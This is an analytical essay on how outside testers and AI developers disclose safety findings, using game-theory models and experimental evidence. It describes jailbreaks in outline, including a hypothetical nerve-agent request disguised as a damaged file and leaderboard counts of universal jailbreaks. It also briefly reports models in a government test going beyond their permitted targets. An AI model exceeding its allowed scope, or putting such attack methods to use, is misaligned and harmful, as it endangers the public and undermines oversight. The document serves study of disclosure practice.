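# Reciprocity and trust in the disclosure of AI safety findings between outside testers and developers

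## What testers and developers exchange, and what each can hold back

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI systems. Most are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The companies add safeguards to stop a model from, for example, helping someone make a chemical weapon. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

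A developer is the company that builds an AI system and can change it. An external tester is anyone outside the developer who looks for flaws in the system. The tester produces safety findings, which are evidence of a flaw in the model or its safeguards, or evidence that a test found none. Private disclosure means telling the developer, and public disclosure means telling users, governments, rival developers or everyone. In coordinated disclosure, a compromise adopted in computer security decades ago, the tester reports privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo.

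Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, from October 2026, describes oversight of AI developers as voluntary, with the companies keeping considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public. But developers keep releasing models, and many of the same testers come back for the next one. One hope is that these repeated dealings keep both sides honest. Whether they can depends first on what each side has to trade.

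### Who the testers are

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts testing by how closely the tester is tied to the company: in-house work, work under contract, and work by people with no contract, with grey areas in between.

Independent researchers have no contract with the developer and need no invitation. They use the same product as any customer, under the same terms, which may forbid the probing. They may also have nowhere to report what they find. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no disclosure channel at 36% of 264 AI vendors. Some researchers join a bounty programme, in which a developer pays for flaws found under its rules.

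Contracted evaluators often work on a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three types of work. Outside laboratories run their own tests; reviewers check the company's methods; and specialists, such as biologists, try the model on tasks from their own field. The type of work affects how much an evaluator can see independently. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat them. Those reviewers depended on the material OpenAI gave them.

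Government institutes also test by agreement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that the two companies have shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Embedded evaluators have the closest access, since they work inside a developer much as employees do. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has six researchers with such access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

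### What changes hands

The tester gives the developer the finding and promises to delay disclosing it publicly, so that engineers can repair the flaw before attackers hear of it, and to be discreet about anything else seen during testing. Developers value these promises nearly as much as the finding itself. They also value a clean result, which they can cite to customers and governments.

In return the developer offers several kinds of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access opens the internals fully. The European Union's code of practice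 for general-purpose AI suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit testers' access. An evaluator could leak a design, misuse a model that has no safeguards, or pass know-how to a competitor that is also the evaluator's client, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with technical controls and practices from other industries. When a developer refuses access, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing result.

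When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. In exchange, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text (METR, 2026). For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also received internal documents and interviewed key employees.

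Developers can also offer testers fixes, credit, money and permission to publish. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI offers to pay all its contracted assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

| What changes hands | Who holds it | How the holder can keep it back |
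|---|---|---|
| The finding | Tester | Stay silent, leave out the method, or report only some of the trials |
| Delay | Tester | Publish before the fix |
| Discretion | Tester | Pass confidential details to rivals or the press |
| Access | Developer | Offer only the public product, or only a few days |
| Information | Developer | Redact documents, answer questions narrowly |
| The fix | Developer | Do nothing, or block only the wording in the report |
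| Credit | Developer | Leave the tester out, or claim to have known already |
| Money | Developer | Grade the flaw as minor, or hire someone else next time |
| Permission to publish | Developer | Refuse, stall or ask for cuts |

Testers sometimes have something to disclose as well. In the summer of 2026, two of them had to tell OpenAI about accidents in their own tests. Irregular, a security firm, had meant to seal its test environment off from the internet but failed to do so, and a model broke into a real website whose address happened to match that of a fictional target. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and models from OpenAI and another laboratory used it to go beyond the permitted targets. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI noticed on 28 July and told the company on 3 August. An investigation can easily take six days, but during that time OpenAI depended on its tester's candour,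 whereas testers usually depend on the developer's.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software, where a bug is usually in a particular piece of code and a patch removes it. Flaws in AI models differ in ways that leave more room for dispute.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a flaw may appear in only some runs. When CAISI combined conventional security holes in ChatGPT Agent with a technique for hijacking the AI, the attack succeeded about half the time. Longpre and Appel therefore want a report on harmful outputs to state how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts. This rate gives the two sides something to dispute that a simple crash would not, because a tester can choose prompts that raise it and a developer can choose prompts that lower it.

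A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards will often defeat another's, because the systems resemble each other. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) concludes that universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, are coordination problems rather than a single vendor's bugs. An agreement between one tester and one developer cannot resolve a flaw that affects several companies.

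A fix may also be partial. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early analysis that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability and can make the system perform worse. How far this still holds is disputed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Both work on the testers' side, Gleave as head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and this may colour their account of the companies' conduct. The disagreement matters in practice because outsiders can't tell whether a developer is slow or unwilling unless they know how long a proper fix takes.

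### One flaw, from discovery to publication

An invented case shows where people can hold back information. Ines, an independent researcher, gets company A's model to give instructions for a nerve agent by disguising her request as a damaged computer file. The method works in 30 of 100 tries. She can record all 100 tries or only the 30 that worked. She can drop the matter or sell the method. She also wonders whether it would work on models from companies B and C, but testing them may break their terms of use, and she might prefer not to know. Suppose she tries it and it works on both.

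When the tester writes to Company A, she can send the whole method or keep part of it as leverage, and if the bounty rises with severity, she has a reason to exaggerate. She can also choose not to tell Companies B and C. Company A can choose not to answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silences, because a record of a known risk could later help a plaintiff. That is a guess, and an overloaded inbox would produce the same silence. If Company A does answer, it can call the flaw minor, since it grades the severity itself, or say that its own staff had already found the flaw.

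Three weeks later A announces a fix. Ines repeats her hundred tries and gets two successes. A may have dealt with the whole family of disguises, or may just have trained a filter to spot damaged files, and only A knows which. B and C are still exposed. A could warn them, or could leave its competitors with the problem. Ines could warn them too, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say her right to tell a second company is unclear if she signed an NDA to enter A's bounty programme. A third-party coordinator would fill this gap by receiving reports, passing them to every affected developer and managing the embargo. Without one, Longpre and Appel observe, many researchers tell a single developer or nobody.

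A asks Ines to delay publication by ninety days, and then by ninety more, which may be an honest request or a stall. Ines can break the embargo to get attention or to force A to act. If she hopes for contract work from A, she can write a milder account than her notes support. A can state in its own documents that outsiders tested the model and omit what they found. If everyone keeps quiet, the public can't tell that Ines found anything.

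### Honesty toward the other party, honesty toward the public

Ines and A could treat each other impeccably, with a full report, a prompt fix and fair pay, and still agree never to tell anyone else. A tester and a developer can therefore be very honest with each other while disclosing little to the public.

METR's work shows the difference. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could read more than the public could. METR (2026) had also seen a newer draft, which it expected the public version to come to resemble, and it undertook to publish an updated review if any differences materially affected its opinions. A note at the top of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol told readers that OpenAI had a right of approval. OpenAI says that it reviews such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but readers of the approved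 text cannot check what, if anything, was removed. Reviewers with private access can still criticize a developer publicly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, though this one example cannot show how many other reviews came out softer.

The public has a stake in disclosure because it bears much of the harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI systems often hurt people who never bought them; a biased tool for pre-trial decisions is more likely to harm the accused than the court that purchased it. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms, which economists call negative externalities. Yet the public signs no NDA, controls no access, and usually does not know that a particular negotiation is going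 on. Tester and developer can therefore both gain from staying silent while others are harmed. The paper notes a parallel in ordinary markets, where companies that cooperate to fix prices gain at their customers' expense. Showing that cooperation benefits those who cooperate is therefore not enough to show that it benefits anyone else.

A working recipe for defeating a safeguard helps attackers until the developer fixes the flaw, so a limited delay may serve the public better than immediate publication. If the finding is never published, however, the public does not learn that the flaw existed, how long it stayed open or who else had it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for testers as ways of getting out information that developers do not volunteer. These measures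 would represent the public's interests in a bargain between testers and developers that it has no part in.

### Trust and incentives

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, is a compact way to describe the bargain. A game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what all the players do. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation that could arise. A payoff is a number for how much a player values a result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

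Askell and colleagues use these tools to study a related problem, whether rival AI developers will each invest enough in safety. Their players are two companies in the same position. What follows applies the method to testers and developers, whose positions differ and whose relationship Askell and colleagues did not study.

Let Ines "cooperate" by reporting privately and waiting, and "defect" by publishing at once. Let A cooperate by fixing the flaw and crediting her, and defect by stalling. Write *p* for the probability that Ines gives to A's cooperating. Her payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if she waits and A stalls, *c* if she publishes although A would have cooperated, and *d* if she publishes and A would have stalled. Waiting is the better choice for her when

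*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

In this sense, trust is *p*, and the incentives are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. With the invented values *a* = 4, *b* = −2, *c* = 3 and *d* = 0, the condition becomes 6*p* − 2 > 3*p*, so Ines waits only if she thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to deal fairly. At *p* = 0.5 she publishes. If a cooperative A also pays a bounty worth 2, *a* rises to 6 and the threshold drops to 0.4, so Ines waits, though she trusts A no more than before. Without the bounty, a good record at A could have had the same effect by raising *p* to 0.8. But if publishing at once would bring her so much attention that *c* = 5 while *a* is still 4, the condition requires *p* > 2, which is impossible, so she publishes however much she trusts A.

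Distinguishing trust from incentives helps to diagnose a failure, since a developer that nobody believes needs a different remedy from one that has more to gain by stalling. In practice, the two affect each other. Askell and colleagues argue that better incentives make cooperation more likely and so raise trust, and that visible distrust on one side breeds distrust on the other. They also admit that their model is crude, because real cooperation comes in degrees and a player may not be able to tell whether the other has kept an agreement. That weakness matters more for AI flaws than for most things, because a sincere partial fix and a grudging one can look identical from outside. The public's losses count in the payoffs only as far as Ines or A cares about them.

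The sum also covers only a single encounter. If A expects to need Ines's help with its next model, and she expects to want access to it, then whoever stalls or publishes now risks losing the other's cooperation later. Each side can then practise reciprocity, basing its conduct on how the other behaved before. Askell and colleagues expect repeated problems of this kind to be easier to solve than single ones, because the players can build trust early and fear retaliation.

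## When repeated dealings make honest disclosure pay

In the last version of Ines's story, publishing at once would bring her so much attention that she did it no matter how much she trusted company A. Suppose that A also gains by stalling, whatever she does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Expecting to deal with each other again can make cooperation the better choice, if both sides care enough about those future dealings.

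### A single round

Let a round be the testing of one new model. Cooperating means what it did in Ines's case, but defecting now also covers a tester who withholds part of the finding and a developer who belittles it and keeps the tester quiet. Each player has four possible payoffs:

- *T*, for temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- *R*, for reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
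- *P*, for punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Theorists usually add the condition that 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that the players can't do better by taking turns cheating each other. The numbers below are invented and meet both conditions. The tester's payoff comes first in each cell.

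| | Developer fixes and credits | Developer belittles and silences |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester reports fully and waits** | 3, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Tester withholds or publishes at once** | 5, 0 | 1, 4 |

The tester does better by publishing at once, whatever the developer does. She gets 5 rather than 3 if the developer is fair, and 1 rather than 0 if it belittles her. The developer also does better by belittling her in either case, getting 10 rather than 6 if she waits and 4 rather than 0 if she publishes. So she publishes, the developer belittles her, and they get 1 and 4. They would have got 3 and 6 if she had waited and the developer had been fair. The developer's larger payoffs don't affect the result, because each player compares only its own payoffs.

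In the table, the tester and the developer choose at the same time. In practice, the tester usually reports first and the developer then decides what to do with the report, so a tester who cooperates is more exposed than the table shows. The developer's temptation is the same in both cases.

### How the next round changes the sum

Now suppose the tester and developer meet again over the next model, and perhaps the one after that. The continuation weight, *δ*, is how much the next round counts relative to this one. It equals a player's patience multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. Suppose also that each side threatens permanent punishment, cooperating until the other defects and then never cooperating again.

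A player who always cooperates gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + …, or *R*/(1 − *δ*). A player who cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*),

which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains today, and the bottom is that gain plus what the cheat loses in each later round. A bigger temptation therefore raises the threshold, and a worse breakdown lowers it. Ines's numbers (*T* = 5, *R* = 4 and *P* = 0) give a threshold of 0.2. With repetition, she would wait for a developer that she expected to cooperate, even if the next round counted only a fifth as much as this one.

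The pair in the table need more than that. The tester's threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, and the developer's is (10 − 6)/(10 − 4), or 0.67. If both have a patience of 0.9, meaning they value a payoff in the next round at nine-tenths of the same payoff now, and there is a 0.7 chance of another round, then *δ* is 0.63. The tester would keep her side of the bargain, but the developer would not, because honest dealing is worth 16.2 to it in total, while cheating once and then facing permanent hostility is worth 16.8. A tester who works this out expects the developer to cheat, so she doesn't wait either.

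If the chance of another round rises from 0.7 to 0.8, *δ* becomes 0.72. Honesty is then worth 21.4 to the developer and cheating 20.3, so cooperation holds. An outsider would find it hard to tell the two situations apart, because they last 3.3 and 5 rounds on average.

The developer's threshold also depends on how much it would lose without this tester. If it could easily hire another laboratory, a breakdown might leave it with 5.5 a round instead of 4. Its threshold would then be 0.89, and at a patience of 0.9 it would have to be about 99% sure of another round for honesty to be worthwhile. An independent researcher who tests only once cannot punish the developer in a later round, so any punishment has to come from other testers or a third party.

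Permanent punishment is also a crude threat. It would have a tester give up years of access over one slow fix, and after the quarrel both sides would gain by starting afresh, so the developer may not believe that she would go through with it. A milder strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other's last move. Someone who cheats once against tit for tat and then behaves gets *T* followed by *S*, where honesty would have brought *R* twice. So cheating doesn't pay if *R* + *δR* ≥ *T* + *δS*, or

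*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

The earlier condition still applies, since a player could also cheat in every round. Each player's threshold is therefore the higher of the two. The tester's rises from 0.5 to 0.67 because she loses three points once for a single cheat under tit for tat, rather than two points in every later round under permanent punishment. The developer's stays at 0.67. At 0.72, tit for tat is enough to keep both honest, but only by a small margin.

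### When everyone knows the last round

This assumes that neither side ever knows which round will be the last. Suppose instead that a contract covers three models and rules out a fourth. In the third round, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the second round can change that, they defect in the second as well, and by the same argument in the first. Taken strictly, the argument implies that a relationship fixed at ten rounds can't support cooperation, while an open-ended one that lasts five rounds on average can.

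Economists have tested in the laboratory whether the prospect of future dealings makes people cooperate, usually by paying volunteers small sums for the points they earn in a prisoner's dilemma played on computers. To imitate an open-ended relationship, a random draw after each round decides whether the same two people play another. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared such games with games of fixed length and found that people cooperated significantly more when they didn't know which round would be the last.

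People cooperate more in the early rounds than the strict argument predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, survey this literature and note that people in games of known length often cooperate at first, but their cooperation collapses towards the end and is close to zero in the last round. In one experiment in the survey, players chose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. They cooperated more when the game might go on. Very few cooperated when told that the round was the last and that their partner was cooperating in it. However, in another experiment, on contributions to a common fund, people gave no more when the ending was random.

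Honest disclosure between testers and developers is at risk when both can see that their dealings are about to end, such as during work on the last model under a contract or in an evaluator's final months before a new job. A developer that wants candour from its testers therefore has a reason to keep renewal plausible, and so does a tester who wants prompt fixes.

### Good and bad equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce, provided each player gets more than it could secure without the other's help. In the example, these minimums are 1 for the tester and 4 for the developer.

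The theorem allows some very bad bargains. For example, the developer might alternate between treating a finding fairly and belittling the next, while the tester faithfully reports everything. Her payoff would average 1.5 a round and the developer's 8. If both expect any departure from this pattern to end all cooperation, neither gains by departing once the continuation weight is above about 0.85. A tester who cares a great deal about future access may therefore put up with treatment that a less patient one would refuse. The theorem also doesn't account for anyone outside the game, so an arrangement in which both sides profit by hiding a flaw can be as stable as an honest one.

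Theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium two people will reach, but laboratory data give some idea. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In each experiment, people played a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round when the continuation weight was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was too low. The threshold matters, but about half of the people above it still defected from the start. As Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, this contradicts the common assumption among economists that players who can sustain cooperation will do so.

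Part of the explanation is that nobody knows what the other player intends. The first threshold assumes a partner who will certainly cooperate until crossed, and it leaves out *S*, the cost of being wrong about that. A stricter test, which game theorists call risk dominance, supposes that the partner is equally likely to be such a cooperator or to be someone who always defects. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

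*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

On this test, the hypothetical tester needs a value of at least 0.6 and the developer needs at least 0.8. The value of 0.72, which had seemed high enough to make honesty worthwhile for both, is too low for the developer. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when cooperation is possible in equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as little as those who meet only once.

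The same calculation shows how much trust each side needs. At a continuation weight of 0.72, the tester should cooperate if she thinks the developer is at least 24% likely to be a cooperator, while the developer should cooperate if it thinks she is at least 78% likely to be one. A longer expected future lowers the trust a player needs, though some is still necessary. For example, the developer's threshold would fall to 50% if the chance of another round rose from 0.8 to about 0.89.

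Passing the stricter test doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the seventh game, 56% of people began by cooperating where cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 16% elsewhere. By the fifteenth game, the rates were 63% and 20%. Cooperation rates were very high only where the conditions were much better than the minimum.

The prospect of further rounds affected cooperation more once people had experience. For a typical set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases initial cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner if their last partner had done so. If testers behave similarly, a developer's conduct will affect how they approach other developers. However, a laboratory volunteer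 can play fifteen games in an afternoon, while a tester may work through only a few model releases in a year, so testers could take much longer to learn.

These results may not apply outside the laboratory. The players were anonymous volunteers who had equal payoffs and mostly couldn't talk to each other, whereas testers and developers know who they are dealing with, sign contracts and have unequal power. Two-thirds of the pooled choices also come from articles that one or both of the survey's authors wrote, though they report that the main results hold without those articles.

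Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, altruism had no systematic effect on which participants cooperated, and their main motive seems to have been long-run gain. Safety researchers may well care more about the outcome than volunteers care about points, but in the model that concern is part of the payoffs. A tester who hates to see a dangerous recipe in circulation gets a smaller payoff *T* from publishing early, so a smaller prospect of future dealings is enough to make her wait.

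### Honest mistakes

So far each side has seen exactly what the other did. In practice, either side can appear to defect without meaning to. A may take seven weeks over a fix because the retraining is difficult, while Ines sees only seven weeks of silence. A's fix may work against most disguises but fail on the few she tries. Ines may accidentally reveal a detail at a conference.

Tit for tat handles such mistakes badly. Its reputation rests on winning two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The first had 14 entries and games of fixed length. The second had 62 entries, and each game went on to another round with probability 0.99654. But at that probability a game lasts 289 rounds on average, and no moves were misread in either tournament. Tournaments are also designed to find strategies that score well, and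 Dal Bó and Fréchette observe that these may not be the ones people use.

Suppose Ines and A both play tit for tat, and A's fix is late by accident. In the next round, Ines copies what she took for a defection and publishes early, while A, which saw her cooperate, behaves well. The round after, A retaliates for the early publication, while Ines cooperates because she just saw A behave well. They keep alternating like this until another mistake occurs. That mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lead to mutual defection, which only a further mistake can end.

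Over a long relationship the four possible outcomes become equally common, so each side cooperates half the time. The tester's average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25 instead of 3, and the developer's is 5 instead of 6. Rarer mistakes don't improve these averages, because they make the quarrels last longer as well as the peaceful phases. A short relationship may avoid these losses. If each side errs once in twenty rounds, five rounds pass without any mistake about 60% of the time.

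The table below follows a single mistake by the developer in round 2, with the tester's move first. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| What both sides play | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | C, C | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit for tat | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Generous tit for tat, if the tester forgives at once | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
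| Win-stay, lose-shift | C, C | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite tit for tat | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |

In generous tit for tat, a player forgives some defections at random. A player who cheats once and then cooperates gains *T* − *R* now and loses *R* − *S* in the next round, unless the other side forgives. If *f* is the chance of forgiveness, cheating brings no net gain as long as *δ*(1 − *f*)(*R* − *S*) ≥ *T* − *R*. When players are very patient, with *δ* close to 1, each side in the example can forgive about one defection in three. At that rate, a quarrel that starts by accident ends after two retaliations on average.

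When the two sides expect fewer future dealings, they can forgive much less. At 0.72, the same condition allows each side to forgive only about one defection in fourteen, because the threat of retaliation is barely sufficient even without forgiveness. A tester who overlooks a larger share of delays gives the developer a reason to delay.

Win-stay, lose-shift means cooperating if both sides made the same move last time and defecting otherwise. It ends a quarrel after one round of mutual defection, so that round is the only punishment for cheating. The invented developer would gain 4 by cheating and lose only 2 in the next round, so this strategy can't keep the developer honest at any continuation weight. A player who uses it against someone who always defects will cooperate every second round and be cheated each time.

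Contrition avoids this weakness. A player who has defected by mistake accepts one act of retaliation without responding in kind, and both then return to cooperation. Deliberate cheating is punished as heavily as under ordinary tit for tat, so the threshold stays at 0.67. But contrition works only if the player at fault knows it. If A's fix was late, A can accept one early publication and resume cooperating. If the fix was sound and Ines was unlucky in her retest, A sees her retaliation as unprovoked. Contrition can't end that quarrel, so one side has to forgive.

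People seem to grasp much of this without any theory. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated games in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as large.

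At the three higher ratios, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 32% at the lowest ratio. They were also slower to punish than in games without mistakes. At a ratio of 4, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 66% of cases, compared with 42% when the computer did not change their moves. Many retaliated only after two defections in a row, and some explained in a questionnaire afterwards that they had assumed the first was a mistake.

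Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each strategy would score against the mix of strategies people had played. At a ratio of 4, retaliating only after two defections in a row would score 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for ordinary tit for tat, 24.0 for permanent punishment and 21.0 for constant defection. Win-stay, lose-shift would score 25.4, but nobody seems to have used it. This patience therefore had only a small advantage over ordinary tit for tat, while giving up on a partner for good lowered the score much more. FORRT, a project that catalogues attempts to repeat published experiments, lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

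At the lowest ratio the ranking reversed. Constant defection earned the most, 3.7 points, and waiting for two defections earned 1.5. The invented developer's payoffs in the worked example have the same proportions as that game's. One move in eight went wrong in the game, and constant defection was the only equilibrium, even though the chance of another round was 0.875, above the 0.67 required by the formula that ignores mistakes. The match is only partial, because the invented tester has more to gain from cooperation than the volunteers did. Still, a calculation that ignores mistakes can make a relationship look much safer than it is.

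Leniency also invites abuse. At the ratios of 2.5 and 4, defecting in the first round and then retaliating only after two defections would have earned more than any other strategy, though by less than 2%. None of the volunteers appears to have found it. A company with lawyers and a communications department has more time to look for ways to exploit leniency than a student with thirty seconds to choose a move.

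Mistakes also made people more forgiving in other experiments. Across the studies in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, an average of 51% of players used the more elaborate lenient or forgiving strategies when there were mistakes, compared with 15% when there were none. Results were mixed on whether mistakes reduce cooperation overall. In all of these studies, both players saw the same record of what had happened, so their problem was easier than that of a tester and a developer who each hold different evidence.

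### Trade in secrets between rivals

The prisoner's dilemma can describe many kinds of exchange and isn't specific to information. Two economics works on competitors who share knowledge are closer to disclosure, though neither is about testing.

For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers in the 1980s at 11 American steel minimill firms, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. At ten of them, the four largest and six picked at random, staff routinely traded technical know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms trained a rival's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The eleventh firm, Quanex, which other firms had named as an exception, did not routinely trade know-how.

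Most of the trade began when an engineer with a problem called someone he had met at a conference. That person judged how important the answer was to his own firm. He kept it to himself if it was vital, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to know something valuable in future. Nobody kept a tally, but people who had received help felt a strong obligation to return it. Managers were clear about the terms. Chaparral, one of the four largest firms, had a rule of admitting visitors only from mills that admitted its own people.

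The managers weighed the present value of a secret against the caller's future usefulness, which is reciprocity much as the model describes it. Quanex also fits the model. It told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the other mills, though some of them disputed this, and a firm that expects to lose nothing if cooperation breaks down has no reason to cooperate. The evidence is thin, though. The managers were describing their own behaviour, which von Hippel could not check, and pilot interviews elsewhere suggested that such trading was common among aerospace firms and rare among makers of powdered metals.

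An engineer at an AI company and an evaluator who has worked on several of its models may well deal with each other as the minimill engineers did, by telephone and with a rough sense of who owes whom. In other respects the minimills are a poor guide. The mills held the same kind of goods, so one that felt cheated could refuse the other access to its own plant. A tester has no plant and can only withhold the next finding or publish it. The mills also traded mostly small refinements, because engineers held back anything vital. A working method for getting chemical-weapon instructions out of a model is vital to everyone concerned, and the minimills offer no evidence that reciprocity would lead anyone to disclose it. The traders also dealt with each other in good faith while keeping their know-how from mills outside the exchange.

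*Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) offers a different reason for honesty. It models two rivals who take turns developing an idea. They share their thoughts honestly because their information is complementary, meaning neither can produce the next insight without knowing the other's last one. A player who goes silent therefore loses ideas he needs.

In some safety testing, developer A explains how its new filter works, Ines, an outside tester, finds a way to disguise requests so that they get past it, and A designs the next filter around what she found. Each depends on the other's previous step, so both would lose by ending the exchange. If A announces only that it has fixed the flaw, Ines learns nothing she couldn't have found out as an ordinary customer, and she has less to lose by publishing. A also has less reason to continue if its own staff or software can find the same flaws,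 because it doesn't need her next idea.

Stein also follows ideas through a chain in which each person talks to the next. Half-formed ideas travel far, while more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups. If findings about AI systems spread the same way, a vague warning about disguised files might reach the whole industry, while the method that works, which companies B and C most need to hear about, would stay between Ines and A.

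## What each side can check: evidence, silence and severity

Tit for tat and its gentler variants work only if each player knows what the other has just done, and Ines and company A often don't. If A can't tell a careful report from an exaggerated one, it can't reward careful testers. If Ines mistakes a sham fix for a real one, she won't punish it. But some claims are much easier to check than others.

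### What a second test can settle

If Ines says that a prompt gets past the safeguards, A can check by running it. A model's answers vary, so A has to run the prompt many times and allow for chance when it compares its success rate with hers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. The interval is the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. For a model that gets 83 questions right out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

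By the same calculation, Ines's 30 successes in 100 tries imply a true success rate between 22% and 40%. If A repeats her test and gets 25, the two results are consistent, but if A gets 3, either the two sides tested different things or one of them misreported. ISED therefore also calls for evaluators to state the exact model version and settings, the method and any conflict of interest.

A's claim to have fixed the flaw is harder to check. Ines's two successes in 100 tries after the fix are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.6% to 7%. If A had announced that it now blocks 99% of such attempts, her result wouldn't contradict that claim, because she would get two or more successes about a quarter of the time even if it were true. More tries would give her a more precise rate for her old prompts, but to learn whether the fix covers other disguises, she would have to invent some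 or see how A built it.

A test that finds nothing may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the search was weak. The best remedy is for testers to report how hard they looked. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. It found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A working jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while the search cost more than $14,200 on each of the other two models and found none.

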